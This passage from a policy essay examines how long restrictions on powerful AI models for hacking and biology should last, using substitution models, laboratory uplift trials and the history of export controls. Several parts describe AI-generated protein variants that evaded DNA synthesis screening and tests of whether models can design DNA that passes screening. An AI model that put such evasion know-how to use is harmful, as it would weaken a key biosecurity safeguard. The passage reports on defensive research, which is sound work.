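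Anthropic's Defense Access now covers such work, but it aims to decide on applications within two days, which is too slow for a company that applies after an attack has begun. The Hugging Face attacker moved through several internal systems in one weekend. *Stop Defending at the Refusal Boundary*, from the technology services company WWT, advises every company that defends software to get a verified account before it needs one. Both developers' programs still block some subjects for everyone, including command-and-control, the methods attackers use to direct machines they have taken over. The Hugging Face logs contained such material, so even a verified user might have had some requests refused.

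Giving more defenders access also creates more ways for a model to leak. Just Security reports that at least one group gained unauthorized access to Mythos through one of Anthropic's vendors. Wider access can therefore shorten L, the time until attackers get the capability, as well as D.

### Who does a limit delay?

Commey models how quickly different groups find a substitute for a restricted AI model. In the main example, capable adversaries take 12.6 months on average and ordinary defenders take 17.1, so adversaries get the capability four and a half months earlier. Commey proves that, in general, a limit gives adversaries more access time than defenders if and only if adversaries find substitutes faster.

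This alone does not mean that the developer should release the model. Commey also calculates how much release would add to each group's chance of having the capability at a given date. The figures below apply Commey's example one year after the model becomes available:

| Group | Chance of having a substitute under the limit | Increase if the developer releases the model |
|---|---|---|
| Capable adversaries | 61% | 39 percentage points |
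| Ordinary defenders | 50% | 50 percentage points |
| Opportunistic attackers | Close to 0% | Close to 100 percentage points |

Release helps defenders more than capable adversaries, but it helps opportunistic attackers most. Whether it does more good than harm depends on how many such attackers there are, how much damage they do and how much protection the defenders add. A developer also can't undo a release after publishing the model's parameters.

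The comparison changes again if the capability is more useful to one side. In another of Commey's examples, adversaries find substitutes four times as fast as defenders, but the capability is five times as useful to adversaries. Releasing it then adds slightly more to the adversaries' expected ability than to the defenders'.

No one has measured how quickly attackers or defenders find substitutes. The lag of open-weight models doesn't show which group is faster, because both can download a new model on the same day. If attackers are faster, it must be because they can use routes that defenders can't, such as theft and illegal resale, or because defenders face legal and technical obstacles to using what they download. Hugging Face had few such obstacles and found its substitute during the incident, but a hospital might take much longer.

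### Will selected defenders finish in time?

Defender-first release avoids part of this problem, because the selected defenders don't have to find a substitute. Commey gives the chance that they deploy protection in time as:

m/(m + s) × (1 - e^(-(m + s)t))

Here m is the rate at which defenders deploy protection, s is the rate at which adversaries find a substitute, and t is the length of the head start in years. An average time of six months corresponds to a rate of 2 per year. The first part of the formula is the chance that defenders would finish first if the head start never ended. The second part is the chance that at least one side finishes before the head start ends.

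In Commey's main example, m is 2.5 and s is 0.95, so defenders need 4.8 months on average. With a one-year head start, the first part is 0.72 and the second is 0.97, which gives a 70 percent chance of success.

That example may be too generous to defenders. If adversaries take 5.5 months on average, the middle of the measured lag for open-weight models, s rises to about 2.18. With a half-year head start, the chance falls to 48 percent. The same formula shows what would improve it:

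| Defenders' average time | Adversaries' average time | Head start | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.8 months | 12.6 months | 1 year | 70% |
| 4.8 months | 5.5 months | 6 months | 48% |
| 4.8 months | 5.5 months | 1 year | 53% |
| 2.4 months | 5.5 months | 6 months | 68% |
| 24 months | 5.5 months | 6 months | 14% |

Doubling the head start raises the chance by only five percentage points, because adversaries have usually found a substitute by then. Doubling defenders' speed raises it by 20 points. This favors spending on deployment, as Ee and Kraprayoon propose, over keeping limits in place for longer. The last row is closer to the situation of a volunteer project, which would probably fail even with early access.

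The formula assumes that adversaries are equally likely to find a substitute in the first week and the twentieth. Open-weight models seem to catch up more predictably. If adversaries always took exactly 5.5 months, defenders with an average time of 4.8 months would finish first 68 percent of the time, instead of 48 percent. But the formula covers only the defenders the developer selected, so even a successful head start may leave everyone else exposed.

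### Which policy did best in the model?

Commey then compared four policies by adding up their benefits and harms over time. Controlled access keeps the model on the developer's systems or limits who can use it. A defender-first window gives selected defenders the model before the developer publishes its parameters. Under the other two, the developer publishes the parameters immediately, either with safeguards that experts can remove or with minimal restrictions.

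The result depends on 13 uncertain quantities, including the amount of opportunistic misuse and the speed at which each side finds substitutes. Commey tried 2,048 combinations of values and recorded which policy did best in each:

| Policy | Share of combinations in which it did best |
|---|---|
| Open weights with safeguards | 43.6% |
| Defender-first window, then open weights | 31.3% |
| Controlled access | 18.3% |
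| Open weights with minimal restrictions | 6.8% |

These shares are not probabilities, because Commey chose a range for each quantity and spread the combinations across those ranges without evidence that each combination was equally likely. The shares also depend on the ranges chosen, and controlled access did best in 7.7 percent of combinations with narrower ranges and 32.3 percent with wider ones. Some wins were very small, including 118 of the 642 for the defender-first window.

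Controlled access did best in only 2.5 percent of combinations when opportunistic misuse was in the lowest quarter of its range, and in 38.2 percent when misuse was in the highest quarter. Faster substitution by adversaries had a smaller effect, reducing that share from 25.3 to 12.9 percent. So Schneier's point about capable attackers weakens the case for limits in this model, but the amount of harm amateurs would do matters more.

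We can't learn much from the comparison about the safeguards that blocked Hugging Face, because Commey's definition of controlled access covers both Mythos, which only vetted users can get, and Fable, which the public can use with safeguards. The model therefore can't show whether Anthropic should loosen Fable's safeguards or approve defenders faster. To answer that, developers would need to record how often they refuse legitimate security work and how long defenders wait for an exception, both of which Commey lists as unmeasured.

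## Is biology a harder case than software?

Biology is harder to defend than software once an attack has begun, but it gives defenders more chances to stop an attack before it starts. Some of the best biological defenses would take so long to build that limits on AI could last a decade or more even if no new models came out.

The case for temporary limits on hacking depends on patches, which can be installed remotely, but people can't be protected from a disease that way. A vaccine has to pass trials, factories have to make it, and people have to agree to take it. The harm can also be harder to undo. A company can often restore hacked computers from backups, but a contagious disease can keep spreading long after the attacker has stopped.

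A biological attacker has to do physical work. An exploit can be copied for free, but making a biological weapon takes materials, equipment, a place to work and practical skill. Suppliers can refuse an order, colleagues can become suspicious, and experiments can fail. In its first plan for biology safeguards, OpenAI called access to laboratories and materials a barrier, though not an absolute one. If AI does little to lower that barrier, a new model may not give biological attackers even a temporary advantage.

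### Does AI help novices in the laboratory?

By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 percent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI models. But answering questions about an experiment is easier than carrying one out.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested how much of this knowledge novices could use. For eight weeks, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone in a real laboratory on tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. Half could use only the internet, and half could also use the best AI models of mid-2025, without safety classifiers. Nobody taught the participants the techniques or told them which materials they needed.

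Only 4 of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it. AI users did somewhat better at growing cells (68.8 percent succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the other group), and more of them reached almost every intermediate step. They struggled when a task required exact DNA sequences because the models often gave wrong ones. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

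So few people finished that the trial can't rule out a doubling of the completion rate. Combining results from all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. This is good evidence against a very large effect from 2025 models. Earlier laboratory trials were much weaker evidence, since two listed in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) had eight and ten participants.

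AI helps novices more with biology tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised novices' accuracy on such tasks from about 5 percent to over 17 percent. The exception was a virology test with long written answers, on which people without AI did about as well.

AISI has reported more worrying results. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus, and AISI's internal studies found that novices with AI can succeed at hard laboratory tasks. These findings are compatible with the trial by Hong and colleagues. Writing a plan is desk work, and some novices in the trial succeeded at hard tasks without AI, so a novice's success with AI doesn't show that AI caused it.

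These trials are also slow. Hong and colleagues began theirs in June 2025 and published the results almost eight months later, by which time Anthropic had released Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* recommends running such trials about every six months and building safeguards before a trial shows they are urgently needed. Developers who waited for laboratory evidence on each model would usually be making decisions about one that had already been replaced.

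Newer evidence is thin. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) described a small trial in which novices had five hours to plan the reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus, using either Reflection's new model or Kimi K3, an existing open-weight model. Nobody tested the plans in a laboratory, and the result was not statistically significant. Reflection's laboratory trials for more capable models are at an early stage.

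A later generation of AI could weaken the barrier posed by physical lab work without making novices more skillful. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* reports that AI agents can increasingly run biological design software on their own, and that automated laboratories may eventually do the physical work too. If they do, the trial's most reassuring finding, that people fail at the lab work, would matter less.

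### Why did the limits on biology widen?

Anthropic's limits on biology used to be narrow. The company released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people make weapons (*System card*, 2025). The main concern was a person with basic scientific training trying to produce a known weapon, and its classifiers blocked only a small set of questions about biological weapons.

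In June 2026, Anthropic blocked most biology and chemistry requests to Fable 5 because it was concerned that well-resourced malicious actors would seek help with highly risky research, and because its models had become better at real scientific work. This added a second threat, that of a skilled team designing a new weapon.

Stopping a skilled team requires blocking a much wider range of requests, because the team's requests can look like ordinary research. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed after isolating parts of a snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A classifier that flags only weapon recipes could miss a dangerous request that resembles such research.

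Anthropic's public example of the models' new ability was a test on the outer shell of a harmless virus that carries gene therapies into cells. Mythos 5 had to predict which of 1,000 altered versions of the shell would still assemble correctly. The laboratory results were unpublished, so the model could not have memorized them. Using reasoning alone, it outperformed a specialized protein model.

That result is a weak reason for changing the limits in June. Every model Anthropic tested from Sonnet 4.6 onward also beat the specialized model, and Anthropic had released several of them with only the narrow block. Only Mythos 5 remained accurate when given misleading training data, which made the other models worse. Shell assembly is also the simplest trait to predict in this setting, and success at it does not show that a model could design a dangerous virus.

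A better reason came from an exercise in which six biologists, each paired with an AI expert, used Mythos 5 to plan a defense against an engineered rice disease. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease, but two of the three teams without a specialist outperformed all the teams with one. The teams finished in 16 hours, and graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. This suggests that the model can substitute for some rare expertise, although there were only six teams and nobody tested the plans in a laboratory. In a separate trial on catastrophic attacks, none of five teams produced a plan without critical gaps.

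Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 could not yet replace the world-leading specialists a new weapon would require, but found this "much less clear and obvious" than for earlier models. In an outside review, MCNAIR found that the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1 depends mostly on tests run by people. Those tests are reassuring mainly because the models showed weak original ideas and poor strategic judgment, but a later generation could improve at both.

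Mythos 5.1 was already better at some practical design work. Anthropic had outside laboratories test proteins the model had designed to attach to 12 targets, and almost half worked, compared with a typical 10 to 15 percent. The company judged that the model still fell short of the next risk level and kept the same limits on biology research. Anthropic again reserves that research for vetted organizations in the newest version, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

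Anthropic let the public search for software flaws again within months, but in biology it has unblocked only everyday and clinical questions. The biology restrictions do resemble a rolling limit in one way, because blocked requests now go to a newer Opus model than they did in June. The public therefore gets better help with biology over time while the strongest model stays restricted.

OpenAI restricts who can use its specialized biology model more than which subjects the model can discuss. In June 2025, as its models approached the "High" level of biological capability in its framework, OpenAI announced stronger safeguards. A year later, OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) rated a new biology model High but below Critical, the top level. Because only approved organizations can use this model, OpenAI trained it to answer advanced biology questions and left out the real-time blocking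 that its flagship public models have. The model still refuses requests that would help someone make a weapon.

OpenAI's tests found much less design ability than Anthropic's did. When GPT-Rosalind-5.5 designed DNA to attach to certain proteins, it beat a simple free tool about 14 percent of the time, far below the 80 percent OpenAI would consider significant. The two companies tested different tasks, so the difference doesn't show that Anthropic overestimated the risk.

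In September, OpenAI added a way to make GPT-6 Astra refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from users the company has flagged as high risk. Neither company has removed its main biology safeguards as its models have improved.

### A screening gap, opened and partly closed

Many biologists buy custom DNA from companies that can compare each order with known dangerous sequences before filling it. *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders* calls this step a key choke point, because it is where a digital design becomes a physical substance. Software has no equivalent, since nobody has to approve an exploit before an attacker can run it.

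Screening software works partly by recognizing sequences that resemble known threats, but AI design tools can rewrite a protein so that it looks different and may still do the same thing. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) tested this weakness in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*. As heise online's *Study* describes, they used open-source AI to generate more than 75,000 variants of known dangerous proteins. When they ran these variants through four commercial screening systems, thousands went undetected.

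The researchers then worked with the screening companies to update their software before publishing the results in October 2025. In a second test, the updated software caught 97 percent of the most dangerous sequences, according to the trade site GlobalSpec. The variants existed only as computer predictions, so nobody knows how many would have worked as proteins.

This is the closest biology has come to a software patch. Defenders found the weakness first, fixed it quietly and distributed the fix to a few companies. A miss rate of 3 percent is less dangerous than it would be for a firewall, because a customer whose order triggers an alarm has usually given a name and an address. But the fix only covers orders screened with the updated software, and an attacker could look for a supplier that doesn't screen.

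The fix also covers only one kind of disguise. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre said that predicting dangerous proteins that nobody has created yet is a significant future challenge. A model that could invent such proteins would open a new gap, because the software would have no known proteins to compare them with.

Anthropic already tests its models for the ability to get around DNA screening. Mythos 5 designed workable DNA that passed at least one screening method for 2 of 10 pathogens, short of the 10 needed to reach the company's lower level of concern. Screening updates can take months, and new models may soon require another, so the treadmill argument fits DNA screening fairly well.

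### Detection, vaccines and cleaner air

The other defenses take time to build, and they also take time to take effect once an outbreak begins. Only the building time counts toward D, but a slow response can make a finished defense much less useful.

Early detection gives every other defense more time. Chinese authorities reported the first cluster of Covid cases on December 31, 2019, weeks after the earliest known patients fell ill. Metagenomic sequencing could shorten such delays by reading all the genetic material in a sample, such as sewage, so laboratories can notice a pathogen they weren't looking for. If cases double every five days, detecting an outbreak 20 days sooner means finding it at one-sixteenth the size. OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (June 2026) still listed this sequencing as a potential use of AI in the warning systems OpenAI wants to help build. Wide coverage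 would probably take several years.

Vaccines have the best-known target for speed. CEPI, an international fund for vaccine development, wants the world to be able to produce a vaccine within 100 days of identifying a new threat. The first authorization of a fully tested Covid vaccine came 326 days after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. A volunteer had received an experimental dose after 65 days, so most of the time went to trials and approval rather than design. Researchers can use AI to find a candidate vaccine sooner, but they still have to wait to see whether it protects people.

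The 100-day goal therefore depends on preparation, such as testing vaccine designs for whole families of viruses in advance. In August 2025, the US health department set back some of that preparation when it began winding down 22 projects on mRNA vaccines, the type that was fastest to develop for Covid. Vaccines also have to reach people after they are authorized. A year after the first Covid vaccinations, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose.

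Even a vaccine that met the goal would arrive late in a fast outbreak. If cases doubled every five days and nothing slowed them, they would grow about a million-fold in 100 days. If other measures stretched the doubling time to ten days, cases would grow about a thousand-fold.

Respirators can provide that delay, and they work against any airborne pathogen. A standard N95 mask filters out at least 95 percent of test particles, although a poor fit makes it less effective. Hospitals ran short of masks in 2020, partly because factories could not expand quickly enough. Governments could stockpile reusable respirators, which last for years, but would have to buy them before an outbreak.

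**Cleaner indoor air** can protect people before anyone notices an outbreak. Building owners can bring in more outdoor air, filter indoor air or disinfect it with ultraviolet light. In 2023, ASHRAE, an engineering society, published a standard for reducing airborne infection in buildings, but owners don't have to follow it unless local rules require it. OpenAI's plan lists clean-air technology and better respiratory protection among the measures AI might help develop, but gives no dates for either.

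The building times below are rough estimates:

| Defense | Time to build or update | Time to work in an outbreak | Works against an unknown pathogen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA screening | Months for an update, years to cover every supplier | Acts before the attack | Only if it resembles a known threat |
| Early detection | 3 to 5 years for wide coverage | Days to weeks | Yes, with broad sequencing |
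| Vaccines | 5 years or more of preparation | 100 days as a goal, then months of distribution | No, each needs its own |
| Respirators | 1 to 3 years to build stockpiles | Days, if stored nearby | Yes, if it is airborne |
| Cleaner indoor air | 10 to 20 years for most buildings | Already running | Yes, if it is airborne |

### Could broad defenses end the sequence?

Defenses that work against any airborne pathogen are the best hope of ending the sequence in biology, because a new AI model doesn't make them obsolete. Suppose each infected person infects three others. If cleaner air prevents half of those infections and respirators prevent half of the rest, each person infects 0.75 others on average and the outbreak shrinks. Defenders wouldn't have to know which pathogen it was or which model had helped design it. In the formulas for overlapping windows, fewer generations would open a window.

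The protection would arrive slowly, however. If the upgraded buildings account for only a fifth of infections, and the new equipment prevents 80 percent of those, total infections fall by 16 percent. Cleaner air also does nothing against contaminated food or a crop disease like the one in Anthropic's exercise. A more contagious pathogen would need stronger measures too, because stopping its spread requires preventing a larger share of infections.

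If these defenses take ten years to mature, a limit on the first model that stayed until then would last longer than most people would call temporary, even if no newer models followed. With a new capability generation every five months, 24 generations would arrive in that time. The treadmill argument describes defenders who catch up and then fall behind again, but in biology they may not catch up even once.

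One way a biology limit could end sooner is if evidence shows that AI doesn't help attackers much, and so gives them no temporary advantage. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues supports this for novices using 2025 models, but it didn't cover skilled teams, which are the reason Anthropic widened its limits.

The other is that attackers get the same help elsewhere. Anthropic acknowledges that a determined and well-resourced state would have a significant chance of reaching Mythos 5's unrestricted biology abilities, for instance by stealing the model. Smaller groups would have to wait for a good enough open-weight model. This could happen gradually. In its trial, Reflection tested whether a new model helps more than one people can already use, and a developer could pass that test with every release while the total help keeps growing. If each model gave 10 percent more help than the last,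 the total would more than double after eight releases.

How long a biology limit stays useful is therefore more likely to depend on the diffusion lag, L, than on D. A developer that promises to lift its limits once society can withstand a new pathogen should expect to keep them for at least a decade, and the limits may stop protecting anyone long before then.

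## Could a limit be written so that it ends?

It is easy to write a rule that eventually frees every model, but much harder to write one that leaves any time when no model is restricted. A limit could end in at least four ways:

- **A fixed date.** All limits end on a set day, whatever models exist by then. If lawmakers can renew the rule, this is a sunset clause.
- **A readiness test.** The limit on each model ends when defenses against its misuse are in place.
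- **An open-weight match.** The limit on each model ends when anyone can download one that is equally capable.
- **A fixed delay.** The limit on each model ends a set time after the model first appears.

Suppose new capability generations appear in months 0, 5, 10 and 15, about as far apart as Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra. Defenders need eight months to prepare for each one, and open-weight models catch up in six. The fixed date falls in month 12, and the fixed delay is 12 months. The limits on the first three generations would then end in these months:

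| Ending rule | First generation | Second | Third | Time without limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed date | 12 | 12 | 12 | Everything after month 12 |
| Readiness test, 8 months of work each time | 8 | 13 | 18 | None |
| Readiness test, work halves each time | 8 | 9 | 12 | One month, then three |
| Open-weight match | 6 | 11 | 16 | None |
| Fixed delay | 12 | 17 | 22 | None |

Only the fixed date is certain to end all the limits, but it doesn't depend on whether defenders are ready. The third generation would be restricted for just two months, and attackers would know how long they had to wait.

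The readiness test can stop the treadmill because it ends limits when the danger has passed, but only if defensive work carries over from one generation to the next. If unfinished repairs pile up instead, each limit lasts longer than the one before. The test also has to specify which systems count. If it includes old routers that nobody will ever patch, no model can pass. In biology, even a reasonable test could take a decade to pass.

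The open-weight match and the fixed delay produce rolling limits. A fixed delay has a known length, which helps businesses plan. The length of an open-weight match depends on companies that have no part in the policy, and if they stopped publishing their best models, the limit might never end. Either rule leaves gaps between limits if each model's limit ends before the next generation arrives.

### Export limits on fast computers

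The United States once had an export rule for computers that worked much like the open-weight match. Fast machines can help engineers design nuclear weapons, so exporters needed a license to sell them to countries such as China and Russia. Officials set the speed threshold in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second, and raised it as fast machines became more common.

The speed at which a computer required an export license rose from 195 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second) in 1992 to 190,000 in 2002, according to *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006). By 2004, a typical new desktop computer ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, at least 30 times the 1992 threshold. *Export Controls* (2002), a report by GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, counted seven revisions to the threshold since 1993, most of them in the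 previous two years.

This was a rolling limit. Exporters could eventually sell each machine abroad without a license, but they always needed one for the fastest machines. In January 2006, they still needed a license to sell machines above 190,000 MTOPS to countries of concern. The governments that coordinate such controls had just agreed on a new way to measure speed, so they were updating the limit rather than preparing to end it.

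The limit even outlasted a president's support for it. In January 2001, Bill Clinton said he favored ending the controls because there was no longer a meaningful standard for them. He kept them because the National Defense Authorization Act of 1998 required them. In May 2003, the House of Representatives voted 217 to 207 against repealing that part of the law.

### Why encryption was different

US limits on exporting encryption software also loosened in steps, but they mostly ended. Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. For much of the 1990s, companies could generally export only products with keys short enough that an attacker with enough computing power could find them by trying every possibility. The limit was 40 bits at first and later 56. In January 2000, officials dropped the length limit for most commercial products, although exporters still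 needed a one-time review and could not sell to embargoed countries.

This limit could end because, beyond a certain length, longer keys add little practical security. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, and no ordinary computer could try all the keys of a 128-bit system. Once officials allowed keys of that length, they had no stronger generation left to restrict. Computers, however, kept getting faster, so officials always had a new machine to restrict.

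AI's ability to attack software has so far behaved more like computer speed. If programs start to run out of flaws, limits on finding them could end as the encryption limits did. Encryption also mainly protects its users, so banks, software companies and their customers had a strong reason to oppose the limits on it. Anthropic gave a similar reason when it let the public use Fable to find flaws.

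### What happens to sunset clauses

Surveillance law shows how a fixed end date can be extended repeatedly. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets US agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without individual warrants. Congress passed it in 2008 with an end date in 2012, then renewed it in 2012, 2018 and 2024. The Patriot Act of 2001 also contained powers that were due to expire, and in 2006 Congress made most of them permanent.

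Politicians have a reason to renew a temporary power, because voters may blame them if it lapses and an attack follows, whereas the harm from renewing it is harder to see. Officials deciding whether to renew a limit on AI would face the same pressure.

Even so, end dates have sometimes made a difference. In 2015, the approaching expiry of one surveillance power helped reformers stop the government's bulk collection of Americans' phone records. Three surveillance powers lapsed in 2020 after Congress failed to agree on another extension. A sunset clause at least forces lawmakers to vote, while the computer controls continued without one.

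### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, the Biden administration issued export controls that included both an open-weight match and a fixed delay. Neither was tested in practice.

The match applied to exports of model weights, the parameters needed to run a model independently. According to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the controls initially covered models trained with at least 10^26 computational operations. They exempted open-weight models and any closed model less powerful than the best open-weight one. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* explains that the controls compared models by their number of training operations, so the threshold would rise as developers published larger models.

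This measure is easy to check but a poor guide to danger. Publishing a large, inefficient model could have ended the limit on a closed model that was much better at hacking. A small open-weight model could have matched a closed one at hacking without ending the limit, because its developer had used fewer operations.

The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs US export controls, applied the fixed delay to AI chips in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). The framework gave each approved data center company from most countries outside a group of close allies an allowance per country that grew eightfold between early 2025 and 2027. The bureau chose these amounts to keep companies "approximately 12 months, or one generation, behind" the computing power needed to train the most advanced models, so that it had time to understand each generation's risks and develop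 safeguards before the technology spread. It designed this as a rolling limit, with yearly reviews of the allowances and no end date.

The rule put no new restrictions on using advanced models through apps or online services. It was therefore much narrower than Anthropic's limits on Mythos, which determine who may use the model at all.

On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with the rule, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule and would not enforce it. A year later, GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) found that the rule was still legally in effect because Commerce had not finished repealing it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that the government formally removed most of the rule, including the control on model weights, on November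 19, 2026. The regulation that removed these parts also added license requirements for chip exports to five more countries and for data centers that provide significant computing power to Chinese companies.

### The executive order of June 2, 2026

The current US arrangement for new models sets a time limit for each model but has no end date. In the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), President Trump ordered agencies to design a framework through which developers can give the government early access to their most capable models. The government may have each model for up to 30 days before the developer releases it to other trusted partners, and it can help choose those partners.

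The framework is voluntary, and the order states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing or approval of new models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models the framework covers, using a classified process to test their hacking abilities.

The order counts the 30 days back from a model's release to trusted partners, so they cover only the first stage of a release. *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), from the London think tank Chatham House, instead describes them as coming before general release. The order sets no maximum for how long trusted partners may have a model before the public does, and for Mythos Preview that second stage never ended.

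If a covered model arrived every five months and the government used its full 30 days each time, a model would be under review about a fifth of the time. Chatham House reports that the review period was originally 90 days and shrank after lobbying. At 90 days, the share would have been about three-fifths. Either share would be higher if several developers released covered models at different times.

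Tech Brew reports that the framework applies only to closed, "state-of-the-art" models. The government has not made clear what "state of the art" means. If it means the best models available at the time, the framework will always apply to some models.

The framework may also be less voluntary than it looks, because ten days later developers saw that the government could use export controls to force a model offline. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* argues that without a binding framework and a clear process, the United States is likely to withdraw access case by case.

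### Who should decide when a limit ends?

Neither developers nor officials are neutral judges of when a limit should end. Developers have commercial reasons to keep a limit too long or drop it too early, and officials who control access gain influence over companies and foreign governments.

The computer thresholds show that people who profit from ending a limit can distort the decision too. A coalition of computer companies asked for the 2002 increase. The president's report to Congress predicted that computers close to the new threshold, built with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors, would be widely available by early 2002. GAO contacted the ten manufacturers named in the report and found that only one, Unisys, was making such a machine. Commerce officials had not formally studied foreign availability because, they said, the industry had made its case informally.

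The Commerce Department insisted that its review had been thorough. The State Department accepted that the report had gaps but argued that controls no longer worked, because buyers could link smaller computers together. The State Department may have been right that the limit was losing its value, but the government had relied on the sellers' forecast instead of checking which machines existed. For AI, deciding whether an open-weight model matches the restricted one should depend on tests of a model that people can already download, and whoever runs the tests should sell neither model. AISI and Epoch AI already make such comparisons.

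**Outside reviewers need to start before the decision.** The 2002 increase took effect in March, and GAO published its criticism in August. With five months between capability generations, a review that slow would arrive at about the same time as the next model. Reviewers would need funding and continuous access to test results and patching data. Senior Commerce officials told GAO that the department lacked the resources for availability studies. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, wants Congress to give CAISI, the government's AI testing center, at least $84 million a year. But CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, so it would not be fully independent in judging the department's export controls.

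**Published criteria would let outsiders check the decision.** GAO's *Export Controls*, which examined changes made in 1999, criticized the government for never clearly stating which security interests the computer thresholds protected. Without that, nobody could judge whether a threshold was too high or too low. The NSA's classified test for AI models has the same weakness. Officials have good reason to keep the test questions secret, since developers could train models to pass or fail them. But officials could still publish which abilities count, what result would end a limit and how each model scored.

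**The burden of proof should fall on whoever wants to renew a limit.** The 1998 law instead put the burden on whoever wanted to loosen one. Before raising the level at which exporters had to notify the government of a computer sale, the president had to send Congress a written justification and wait six months. A similar delay for AI would be longer than the interval between Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra, so the delay alone could create a rolling limit.

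The law also required the president to explain how foreign militaries might use the faster computers and how this would affect US security. GAO found both parts of the 2002 justification inadequate, but the increase took effect anyway. A requirement to give reasons is weak if poor reasons have no consequences. A limit avoids this problem if it expires unless someone makes an adequate case for keeping it.

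For an AI model, that case should show what the model can do that open-weight models cannot, and which defenders would finish their repairs if they had more time. The second part may be hard to prove, because extra time does not help defenders much once attackers have found substitutes for the model.

### Is it reckless to promise an end date?

An end date chosen today could fall just as a much more dangerous model appears. The Institute for Progress warns that if AI takes over AI research, in the most worrying scenarios jumps as large as Mythos could come every week or even every day. Officials who had promised to end all limits by that date would have to break the promise or let the public use a model they thought could cause a catastrophe.

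The best reply is that each model's limit should have its own end date and be renewable if there is fresh evidence. The evidence that justified restricting Mythos Preview in April 2026 would not justify restricting it in 2027, after attackers had found substitutes and defenders had repaired their systems. A more dangerous new model could have its own limit, based on tests of that model. The Institute for Progress proposes a similar "if-then" approach to slowing automated AI research, in which officials set thresholds in advance and act only if a company crosses one.

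Good evidence can take too long to collect, though, as the laboratory trials in biology do. Officials could instead allow a short initial limit based on quick tests and require much stronger evidence for each extension.

Ending a limit too early is less dangerous for a hosted model than for one whose weights are public, because the developer can restrict a hosted model again. A rule could therefore set an early end date for public use of a hosted model and require more evidence before the developer publishes the weights.

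Whether this approach stops the treadmill depends on how often reviewers grant extensions. Suppose each initial limit lasts three months, each extension adds three more, and a new generation arrives every five months. Without extensions, two months out of every five are free of limits. If reviewers extend only the second generation's limit, because only that generation is dangerous enough, its limit overlaps with the third generation's, but there are still two free months before the second limit starts and two after the third ends. If reviewers extend every limit once, each lasts six months, so the next limit always starts before the last one ends and no free months remain.
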